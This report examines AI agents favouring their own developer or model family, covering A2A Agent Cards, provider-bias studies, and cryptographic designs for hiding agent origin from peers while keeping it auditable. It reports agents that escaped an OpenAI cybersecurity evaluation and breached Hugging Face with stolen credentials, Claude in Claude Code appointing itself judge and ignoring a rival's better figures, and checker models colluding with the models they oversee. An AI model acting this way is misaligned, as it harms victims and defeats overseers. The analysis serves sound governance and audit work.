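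Unlike the airline rules, the Act applies to more than one industry, and gatekeepers must show that they comply. It was partly a response to slow cases under ordinary competition law. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision only in 2024.

The Act would cover some favouritism by AI agents. For example, the Commission could intervene if a designated search engine or virtual assistant used a model that ranked its developer's services first. The Act would probably not cover the lender, because the lender is not a gatekeeper, a loan offer is not a ranking, and the customers who benefit are not the developer's own services. The Act's list of covered services, as adopted, also has no separate category for language models.

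Other laws leave similar gaps. Competition authorities can pursue a dominant firm that uses its position to exclude rivals, but they would have to show dominance and harm to competition, and an unintended bias in a model might not qualify. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race and sex but not their choice of software, although a lender might be liable if people from a protected group used one model far more than others did.

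Private contracts are the remaining option. A marketplace could require every agent to pass a label-swapping audit and exclude those that failed, and the foundations that govern agent protocols might adopt a similar condition. A bank could write a limit on favouritism into its contract with the model's developer and claim compensation if an audit found a breach. But a small lender would have little power to get such a clause, and the customers who received worse offers would not be parties to the contract.

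## Do common technical standards make agents treat each other equally?

Common standards let agents from different developers reach one another, but the evidence so far suggests that equal access does not lead to equal treatment. When models write software that needs an outside service, most choose their own company's services more often than unaffiliated models choose them, even though rival services could do the same job. The main standard for communication between agents also lets an agent name its provider in the first file that another agent reads.

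### From first contact to finished task

Two standards cover most of what happens when one agent hires another. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets out how one agent delegates a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how an agent uses a tool or a source of data. Suppose a shop's agent needs a delivery route, and a logistics firm offers an agent that plans them. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes an exchange of this kind:

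1. The logistics firm publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that describes its agent, at a fixed path on its website. The shop's agent downloads the card.
2. The card lists the addresses where the agent accepts messages and the format each one uses, in order of preference. The shop's software takes the first format it supports.
3. The shop's agent sends a message asking for a route that avoids toll roads. The logistics agent can answer at once or open a task, which has its own identifier.
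4. To plan the route, the logistics agent calls a mapping service through MCP. The service lists its tools with a description of each, the agent's model picks one and sends the inputs, and the service returns a result.
5. The task moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The shop's agent can check for updates, keep a connection open or ask for a notification. At the end it receives the route.

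The shop's agent does not see the call to the mapping service. A2A is designed for opaque agents, so a client learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory, plans or model unless that agent's owner discloses them.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and that June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also manages MCP, a protocol Anthropic created. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), common protocols are meant to save businesses from building a custom connection for every pair of agents.

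*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors that the foundation says would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. The foundation itself had 247 member organisations by August, according to *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (Linux Foundation, 2026). This arrangement keeps the protocol's text neutral, but it does not govern how agents treat the other agents they meet through it.

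Large companies already use the protocol. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Agent Cards on the open web seem to be of poorer quality. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations with an Agent Card, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten.

### What an Agent Card reveals

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0 of the protocol, shows which parts of a card are compulsory.

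| Part of the card | Required? | What it can reveal about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and skills | Yes | Anything the owner writes, including a model's name |
| Addresses for messages | Yes | The company that hosts the agent |
| Provider | No, but an entry must give an organisation's name and web page | The organisation that offers the agent |
| Signatures | No | A key that may lead back to its owner |
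| Links to an icon and documentation | No | A company's logo or website |
| Underlying model | No such field | Nothing, unless the owner mentions it elsewhere |

The provider is the organisation that offers the agent, and it may not have developed the agent's model. A bank that built its agent on Claude would normally enter its own name. The card for The Website Specification, a site about good practice in web design, lists the site's owner as the provider. A2A therefore does not require anyone to disclose the model's name, which was the label that changed Claude's behaviour in Cassel's procurement setting.

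The card can still reveal an agent's origin. When a model developer offers its own agent, the provider entry indicates the agent's likely model family, and a small firm may mention a well-known model in the description to attract customers. Ghumare points out that the card enters the client model's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. A phrase such as "built on Gemini" would then reach the model that decides which agent to hire. In the voting games described earlier, visible family names were enough to split groups of agents into factions.

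The protocol also does not check that a provider entry is true. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare stresses that this does not establish identity, because the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. The foundation's announcement describes signed cards as a form of identity verification, but this is true only for a client that already knows whose key it is. Attackers can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address to redirect work to themselves. If agents favoured one developer's agents, falsely listing that developer as the provider would also become worthwhile.

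### Why more contact might help

The theoretical case for common standards is that they make groups deal with each other more often. *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023) models how this affects cooperation, using a game with two groups of four players and two stages in each round.

In the first stage, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. A unit put into the group's own pool doubles and is split among its four members, who get 0.5 each. A unit put into a common pool triples and is split among all eight players, who get 0.375 each. Keeping the unit is always best for the individual, but putting it into the common pool creates the most value overall. An AI agent might face a similar choice between reporting a scam to its developer's private database and reporting it to one that every developer's agents can read.

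In the second stage, each player meets one other player and can pay 1 to give them a larger benefit *b*. The partner comes from the player's own group with probability *p*. Universal cooperators pay into the common pool and help others who do the same. Parochial cooperators pay into their group's pool and help only members of their own group who do the same. Free-riders never pay or help.

A cooperator does better than a free-rider in its group if the help it exchanges is worth more than the unit it paid in:

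*h*(*b* − 1) > 1

Here *h* is the probability of meeting a partner with whom it exchanges help. Suppose *b* = 2.5 and everyone in a group is a parochial cooperator:

- If players meet only their own group (*p* = 1), then *h* = 1 and cooperation brings 1.5, which is more than the cost.
- If they meet both groups equally often (*p* = 0.5), then *h* = 0.5 and cooperation brings only 0.75, so free-riders do better.

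Universal cooperators could still succeed when the groups mixed, but only if they made up more than two thirds of the population (1/1.5). In the researchers' simulations, free-riders took over instead, so more contact destroyed cooperation when help was worth little. When *b* was 7, parochial cooperators dominated if the groups kept apart and universal cooperators dominated if they mixed, which is the effect of contact that advocates of open standards would hope for.

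Gross and colleagues then ran the game with 336 people, in 42 sessions of eight, for 20 rounds with *b* = 3. In the second stage, people in half of the sessions met only members of their own group, while people in the other half were equally likely to meet someone from either group. Mixing raised the estimated probability of paying into the common pool from 52 to 73 per cent and lowered that of paying into the group's own pool from 37 to 20 per cent, but made no difference to free-riding.

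This happened because of whom people helped. They helped both kinds of cooperator about equally when they met only their own group, but when the groups mixed, they were more likely to help someone who had paid into the common pool. They could see their partner's group throughout, so in this experiment people overcame group boundaries without the labels being hidden.

### What contact needs in order to work

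People in the experiment also saw whether their partner had paid into a pool, which pool it was and, from the second round on, whether the partner had helped someone in the previous round. An Agent Card has no such record, so information about an agent's conduct would have to come from somewhere else, such as a reputation registry.

They also had to use that information to decide whom to help. In further simulations, players who helped any cooperator, whatever its kind, did worse than selective ones. Cooperation could collapse when players who contributed to a pool but never helped were not detected. Language models may be worse than people at using such information, since the agents in the CoopEval experiment cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated.

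The number of groups also matters. When Gross and colleagues divided 128 simulated players into between 2 and 32 groups, each extra group reduced the share of universal cooperators by about 1.2 per cent. This suggests that a market with a few large model families would have more universal cooperators than one with many small families, although Montrey and Shultz's simulations suggested the opposite.

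The biggest difference from an open network is that the experimenters chose everyone's partner. A2A lets agents contact strangers but leaves them to choose which to hire, so favouritism in hiring can undo the mixing that the protocol makes possible. Suppose four model families are equally common. An agent that picks partners at random will choose its own family 25 per cent of the time. If it is three times as likely to pick a candidate from its own family as one from any other, that share rises to 50 per cent (3/6).

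### Which company's services do models choose?

The best evidence comes from programming, where models often choose between companies whose services are open to anyone. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, in which several companies offer comparable services. Ten of the tested models came from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, whose services were among the options. The team grouped OpenAI with its partner Microsoft. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such tie and served as a baseline.

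They measure bias as the rate at which a model chose its own company's services minus the rate at which the baseline models chose them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0 per cent of its answers to single prompts, compared with an average of 28.2 per cent for the baseline models, a bias of 18.8 percentage points. The team also had the models work as agents, using tools over several steps to write a ten-file project.

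| Model | Company | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias when working as an agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
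| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in single answers. Two of the significant differences were negative. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Amazon's services in 11.8 per cent of its answers and Google's in 44.7 per cent, so models do not always prefer their developers' products.

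The study's weak point is its baseline, because the three unaffiliated models differed a good deal. Grok chose Google's services 18.9 per cent of the time and Mistral 33.7 per cent. The team estimated its margins of error by resampling prompts or runs, which does not account for how the baseline might have changed with three other models. The large gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro would probably remain with a different baseline, but a gap of two or three points might disappear.

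Training data could also explain much of the pattern. A company may train its models on more of its own documentation and code, and a model can more easily write code for a service that appears more often in its training data. Catal and colleagues say their results show neither intent nor the mechanism inside the model. A rival supplier loses the sale either way, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding provider names in a list of options will not help much if the model writes code from memory without consulting a list.

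Later choices also tended to match early ones. When the first file Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote used a Google service, Google accounted for 90.3 per cent of the choices in later files that had no technical need to match it. This could be favouritism, but a human engineer might also stay with one company to avoid a second account and bill. The figure also does not show that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that prefers Google would tend to choose it each time.

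### The same model with different software around it

The study by Catal and colleagues included no Anthropic model. *The Quiet Bundling*, an undated blog post by Free Systems, reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The tests placed each agent in three roles and covered about 3,600 decisions in total.

As reviewers, the agents graded 25 pieces of code that the researchers attributed at random to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent gave noticeably better grades to code with its own company's name on it. In contrast, Chae and colleagues found that their judges scored story elements higher when told they had chosen those elements themselves. The results may differ because code leaves less room for taste than stories do.

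The agents were much less even-handed when they had to choose a supplier. The researchers gave them 25 unfinished programs that needed an AI service but were not yet connected to one. With a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80 per cent of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then used invented figures to describe the rival's kit as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to the rival, while Claude stayed with Anthropic in 88 per cent of cases.

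For the third role, each agent designed an evaluation system for a serious matter, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, and appointed a model as judge. Given a free choice, both almost always appointed their own. Claude did so 92 per cent of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave very different results without Claude Code. It chose Anthropic's kit 22 per cent of the time when given a free choice and 16 per cent when the rival's kit was described as better. It appointed itself judge 7 per cent of the time. Claude Code adds its own instructions and a list of "skills", one of which covers building with Anthropic's software. In one session, Claude cited that skill as a reason to ignore the rival's better figures.

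The researchers removed all of Claude Code at once, so they can't tell which part of it produced the preference. The skill is a plausible cause for the choice of kit, but Claude did not mention it when it appointed itself judge. The post reports no similar comparison for Codex. Some of the bias also has an innocent explanation, since people who use Claude Code probably already have an Anthropic account, but that doesn't justify making Claude the judge of a contract dispute.

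### What a standard could add

A2A has no standard registry, so whoever builds a catalogue of agents decides which ones appear and in what order. Catal and colleagues found evidence that both decisions matter. When models working as agents received a list of suitable services, they chose their own company's service 67.3 per cent of the time if it came first and 30.2 per cent if it came last. With different software for running the agents, the figures were 53.1 and 26.5 per cent. When the list omitted that service, they chose it only 0.7 per cent of the time, although the prompt allowed any supplier.

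A standard for catalogues could require that equally suitable agents be listed in a new random order for each search, because no fixed order would be neutral for every model. In single answers, Granite 4.0 H Small chose its own company's service far more often when it came first, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro did so when it came last. Randomising would remove the advantage of a good position but not the preference itself, since models working as agents chose their own company's service 34.9 per cent of the time even with a random order. The standard would also need a rule on which agents get listed, much as the airline reservation rules required a display that covered every participating airline.

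A standard could keep provider details away from the model that makes the choice. The provider entry is already optional, and Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version of the card for one of its products, omits it. A2A also allows an agent to offer an extended card that only authenticated clients can see. A standard could put the provider in the extended card, or require client software to remove names, logos and links before a model reads the card. The software would still need the address and the signature to deliver the message safely. Descriptions would remain a problem, because the owner writes them freely.

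A2A could also carry the standard forms suggested earlier as a way to limit what writing style reveals. Its messages can contain structured data as well as free text, and an agent can declare an extension that its clients have to follow. Lenders could use such an extension to require the same fields from every applicant's agent.

Conformance tests could also check for equal treatment. Existing ones, such as the A2A Inspector, check whether an agent's cards and messages have the right form. A new test could give a client agent two cards that differ only in the provider's name, in random order, and record which agent gets the task. An even-handed client would choose each half of the time. With the same error rates as in the earlier audit, a tester would need about 194 choices to detect a client that chose its own company's agent 60 per cent of the time.

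The test would have to cover the finished product, with the instructions and software that customers receive. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone would have missed the preference that appeared inside Claude Code. The test would also have to distinguish favouritism from incompatibility. A client that does not state which version of A2A it uses counts as using version 0.3, so an agent that supports only version 1.0 will reject its requests. Ghumare notes that the official software kits for different programming languages adopt new versions at different times, and that the JavaScript kit took four months to reach version 1.0. Agents from a developer that relied on a slower kit could be refused more often for reasons unrelated to their name.

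## Can origin be hidden from other agents and still be known to those who need it?

Known cryptographic methods could hide an agent's developer and model family from the agents it deals with, while still letting an auditor or a court identify them. This approach suits agents whose operators cooperate, but it would do little against attackers. Origin would also be hard to keep hidden in a market with only a few large developers, where small clues can reveal an agent's model family.

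### What is lost if nobody knows

If nobody knows an agent's origin, victims cannot trace harm to a developer. In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a system of autonomous AI agents ran the attack. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and worked out the order of events and which credentials the attacker had touched. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model. Hugging Face could repair its own systems, but it could not ask the developer to stop the agents.

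The developer was OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. It needed several days to find this out, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to an evaluation. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
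- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the hostname of one of OpenAI's servers.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, and that it admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the connection only after it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

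Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the agents by comparing evidence each had collected separately. An agent identifier might not have helped much, because agents that break in with stolen credentials have no reason to present their own. A directory matching servers to their owners might have helped more, since Hugging Face could have looked up the hostname and contacted OpenAI.

To recall a faulty model, developers also need to know where it is running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind the attack. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since identified. OpenAI ran these models itself, and a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other firms' agents would have a harder search. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it from everyone at once, but firms that relied on the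 model's past work still need to know which contracts or reports to recheck.

The third loss concerns oversight. Cassel and colleagues point out that safety methods in which one model checks another fail mainly when the checker sides with the model it checks. They add that no one has shown that consideration for other agents causes such collusion in current models. But some models favour their own family, and models from one family may make the same mistakes. Whoever assigns the checker therefore needs to know whether the two models share a family.

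### When disclosure leads to exclusion

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, shows why a developer might prefer not to identify its agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity then declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies visiting software to a website. The string would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

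Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. It claims that Perplexity disguised its AI shopping assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, and that the assistant poses security risks. Perplexity replied that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

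On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even where customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. The ruling did not settle whether an agent must identify itself.

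In September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law. The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon objects that Muse, too, does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

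The amended case against Perplexity is continuing. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). This would fit the appeals court's reasoning that whoever uses the agent is the one gaining access. On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

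Amazon has acted against two developers' agents, so its policy looks aimed at outside shopping agents in general. It also has its own shopping assistant, which gains if rivals stay out. If a design revealed that a visitor was an AI agent but not whose agent it was, a shop could not exclude Perplexity while admitting Meta, though it could still exclude every outside agent.

### Identifiers that researchers have proposed

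In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with it could use to look up information about the system. They thought identifiers would be most useful for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes identity binding from certification. Identity binding links an agent's actions to a legally recognised person or company that can be held responsible for them. Certification lets a third party vouch for how an agent behaves, such as its ability to resist hidden instructions. A lender may need the certificate to decide on a loan, while a court needs the legal identity to decide who must pay for a fraud. If the two are kept separate, the lender can be shown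 the certificate without the legal identity.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, extends protocols that websites already use for logins. One digital token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do, such as spending up to $200 on groceries. A shop can then check that a real customer sent the agent and that the order is within the agent's authority.

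In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an Agent Identity Card that combines four kinds of information, each controlled by a different party. An attacker who took over the operator's account therefore could not also pass the agent off as another developer's product.

| Part of the card | What it records | What it could reveal about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The signing key of whoever built the agent | The developer, if the key's owner is known |
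| Code | A digital fingerprint of the agent's software package | Which agents run the same package |
| Operator | A person verified through a login service such as Google's | The firm that uses the agent |
| Context | The customer account, environment and region in which the agent runs | Possibly the hosting company |

A global registry checks these details, signs the card and keeps a list of revoked cards. When it revokes an agent's card, it also revokes the cards of any agents to which that agent has delegated work. Zou and colleagues present the scheme as a conceptual design and leave performance tests to later publications.

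None of the four parts names the underlying model. If a bank builds its agent on Claude, the card could list the bank as both developer and operator, and a recall of one version of Claude would miss the agent. A registry meant to support recalls would need a fifth entry for the model and its version.

The card also shows the developer to too many parties, since anyone can look it up. Zou and colleagues envisage searches that return only agents from a list of trusted developers. Such searches would protect buyers from impostors, but they would also let a lender's agent shut out every agent from an unfamiliar developer before seeing any applications.

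### Showing different facts to different parties

Role-based disclosure means showing an agent's origin to some parties and withholding it from others. Car number plates work similarly: any witness can write down a plate, but only certain authorities can use it to find the owner's name and address. For teams of agents, Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only what their peers can do. The orchestrator, the software that assigns their work, would keep a record of each agent's provider for debugging and accountability.

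Hiding origin from other agents while revealing it to those who need it is simple when one company runs the whole team. In a loan market, the lender and its customers have no shared orchestrator, so an agent needs a credential that proves some facts about it and hides others. Designers can build one from three existing techniques.

With a persistent pseudonym, the identity registry verifies the agent's operator and gives the agent a random number to use as its name on one platform. The agent keeps that number there but gets a different one on every other platform. This prevents lenders on different platforms from combining their records of the same agent, but it also prevents a good reputation from following the agent. The registry has to limit how many pseudonyms an operator can have, because otherwise a cheat could return under a new one.

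**Selective disclosure.** The agent can prove one fact from a signed credential without showing the rest. A common method has four steps:

1. The registry writes each fact on a separate line, for example "model family: Claude" and "passed the forgery test". It adds a long random number to each line.
2. It turns each line into a fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the line but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. It then signs the list of fingerprints.
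3. The agent sends the lender the signed list, together with the full line about the forgery test and that line's random number.
4. The lender's software recalculates the fingerprint of that line and checks that it is on the list.

Without the random numbers, the lender could calculate the fingerprints of "model family: Claude", "model family: GPT" and a few others, then see which one matched. The registry should also issue separate credentials for each platform, since two lenders that received the same list would know they were dealing with the same agent.

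*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof as a way to prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it. An agent could use one to prove that its model version is not on a list of versions with a known flaw, without stating the version. Trusted hardware can also check private information inside a closed box and reveal only chosen results to chosen users.

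These techniques prove only that the registry signed a statement, which may still be wrong. Allen and colleagues give a similar warning about programs that fetch data from websites, where a proof can show that a weather report came from a given site but not that the report is accurate. If an operator lies to the registry about which model it uses, every later proof will be based on that false information.

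**A sealed identity.** The registry encrypts the names of the agent's developer, operator and model and attaches the encrypted text to the credential. Opening it requires a key, which the registry can divide among several holders so that no single one can use it. Suppose the key is the number 7 and the registry wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. The registry draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 with each step:

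- The first holder gets the line's height after one step, which is 11.
- The second gets its height after two steps, which is 15.
- The third gets its height after three steps, which is 19.

The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so it started at 11 − 4 = 7. A holder who knows only one height cannot tell where the line started, because a line from any starting point could pass through that height. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no hint of the key.

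The rules for opening an identity should be public before any dispute. They might require a court order or signed receipts that show fraud. The holders should record each opening and tell the operator about it unless telling them would interfere with an investigation.

### What each party would see in the loan case

If a customer's agent applies for a loan on a platform where several banks offer credit, the lender needs to know who the customer is, but not which model her agent runs on.

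| Party | What it sees | What it does not see | Why it needs this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's agent | The agent's pseudonym and past conduct, the loan application in a standard form, proof that the agent passed a security test | The agent's model family, developer and operator | To decide on the loan |
| Platform | The pseudonym, the network address and whether the credential is still valid | The model family and developer | To deliver messages and block revoked agents |
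| Identity registry | The agent's developer, operator and model version | The application and the lender's decision | To issue and revoke credentials |
| Auditor | The model family next to each application and decision, without customers' names | Who the customers are | To compare how a lender treats different families |
| Court | The full identity of the agent in dispute | The identities of other agents | To decide who is liable |

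Suppose the application turns out to contain a forged payslip. The lender sends the platform the pseudonym and the evidence, and the platform suspends the agent. Two of the three key holders agree that the evidence meets the published rules and open the sealed identity. The customer may have supplied the forgery, or her agent may have invented the payslip to get the loan approved.

If the agent invented it, the developer can check whether other agents on the same model version do the same. If they do, the registry can revoke their credentials until the developer fixes the fault. Other agents would learn only that those credentials were no longer valid.

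The auditor could not detect favouritism by swapping the labels on identical applications, because the lender's agent would never see a label. The auditor would instead compare the lender's decisions on customers with similar finances whose agents ran on different model families. A gap would suggest that the lender's agent was recognising families from their writing or some other clue. It could also reflect real differences in how well the agents presented their customers' cases, so the auditor would need to read a sample of the applications.

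The registry could also help assign checkers. If a bank wants one agent to review another's credit assessment, it could ask the registry whether the two share a family and get a yes or no. The answer should go only to whoever makes the assignment. An agent that could ask whether a partner belonged to its own family would get the information that led Claude to share more in Cassel's procurement setting.

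### How the arrangement could fail

**Technical details attached to an agent's messages could reveal its developer.** Suppose 1,000 agents use a platform. One in ten runs in the same cloud region as the customer's agent, one in five uses the same software version, and one in twenty received its credential in the same week. If these details are unrelated, only about one agent matches all three (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05). Anyone who knew that agent's developer from another website could then link the developer's name to the pseudonym. The platform can prevent some of this by relaying messages itself, so that lenders never see the agent's network address.

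The credential can leak information too. In Zou's design, each of an agent's skills has a certificate naming the skill's distributor, so an agent whose skills all came from Anthropic would probably be running on Claude. The fingerprint of the code is the same for every agent that uses the same package. Even if nobody could connect the fingerprint to a developer, it would show which agents are alike, and Del Giudice's groups split along arbitrary colours as readily as along family names. Other agents should therefore see neither the certificates nor the fingerprint.

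A recall could also reveal which model family an agent belongs to. If a developer announces a fault and the registry revokes 300 of 1,000 credentials the same day, every partner can infer which family those 300 agents belonged to. The registry could spread the revocations over several weeks, but a dangerous model's credentials would need to be revoked immediately.

Model developers have the expertise to run a registry, but they compete with the agents whose identities they would protect. Dividing the key among several holders reduces the risk that a competitor misuses it. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to open identities improperly and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when there is a good reason to open one.

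| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough holders would open an identity improperly | Chance that a justified opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three holders to agree is better in both respects than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three would block more than a quarter of justified openings. These figures assume that the holders act independently. Two model developers that both wanted to keep out a new rival would not act independently, so at most one of the three holders should be a developer. The others could be a financial regulator and an arbitration service.

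The registry learns each agent's origin when it issues the credential, so dividing the key doesn't hide origin from it. The registry must either be independent of all developers or process applications inside trusted hardware that hides them from its staff. Allen and colleagues caution that such hardware's resistance to tampering and leaks comes with "important provisos".

**Origin may be easy to guess if there are few developers.** Suppose four model families have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. Without any clues, a lender's agent that always guesses the largest family is right 40 per cent of the time. Each fact that an agent proves can improve the guess. If only the two smallest families have passed a security test, an agent that proves it passed has a 67 per cent chance (20/30) of belonging to the larger of the two. If only one family has passed, the proof reveals the agent's family.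 The registry could refuse to certify any fact until it is true of several families, but this would delay recognition for a developer that was first to make its agents safer.

**For open-weight models, the sealed identity should name the operator.** An operator can modify an open-weight model and run its own copy without telling the developer. The developer cannot withdraw such copies and may not know they exist, so naming the developer would do little for a victim. The operator is the party that has to answer for the agent, but it could misstate which model it runs. Trusted hardware could in principle certify that a particular program produced an output, but only if operators ran their agents on it.

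Some operators will refuse to register. The lender could restrict their agents to small transactions or turn them away, which would limit the damage from anonymous attackers but also shut out hobbyists who cannot afford the checks. Neither measure would have stopped the July attack, because its agents got in through a flaw and didn't ask to be admitted.

Some partners have good reasons to ask about an agent's origin. A public body may be forbidden to deal with a certain developer's models, or a bank may know that one model family follows instructions hidden in documents. In many cases a narrower answer is enough. The public body can ask for proof that the model is not on its list of forbidden ones, and the bank can ask for proof that the agent does not have the flaw.

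A partner could combine such questions to work out an agent's family. If there are four families, three yes-or-no questions that each rule one out are enough to identify it. The registry could prevent this by approving questions in advance, requiring a reason for each and limiting how many a partner may ask about the same agent. A lender that asked whether an agent ran on Claude would have to show that the answer was relevant to the loan.

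Amazon might reject this arrangement because it wants to decide which companies may shop in its store. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that outside applications should respect a business's decision about "whether or not to participate", and Amazon could still block every credentialed agent. The arrangement would meet Amazon's complaint that agents do not identify themselves, since it would prove that a visitor was an AI agent with a verified operator and let Amazon trace the agent after a fraud. Perplexity might also object, because even a credential that hid its name would tell Amazon that the visitor was an agent.

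### What the law requires agents to disclose

European and US laws mostly require AI systems to identify themselves as AI to people and developers to give authorities more detailed information. No general rule in either place appears to require one agent to tell another which developer or model is behind it. Disclosing origin only to those whose role requires it would therefore be compatible with most existing duties.

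| Law | What someone must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rule on interaction with people | That a system is an AI, unless this is obvious | The person dealing with it |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Firms that build on the model, and regulators on request |
| EU AI Act, rules on models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
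| California's bot law of 2018 | That an account is a bot, if hiding this would mislead someone in order to sell something or influence a vote | The person dealing with it |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office |

The AI Act's rule on interaction has applied since August 2026 and covers systems that deal directly with people. It does not require a system to name its developer or model, and it does not apply to exchanges between agents. The customer's agent would have to tell a human loan officer that it was an AI, but would not have to tell the lender's agent.

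Model developers must supply documentation to firms that build on their models. A bank that uses Claude learns about the model's abilities and limits from Anthropic, but the bank's customers have no general right to the same documents. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these duties unless their models pose systemic risk, so the law requires the least disclosure for the models whose origin is hardest to trace.

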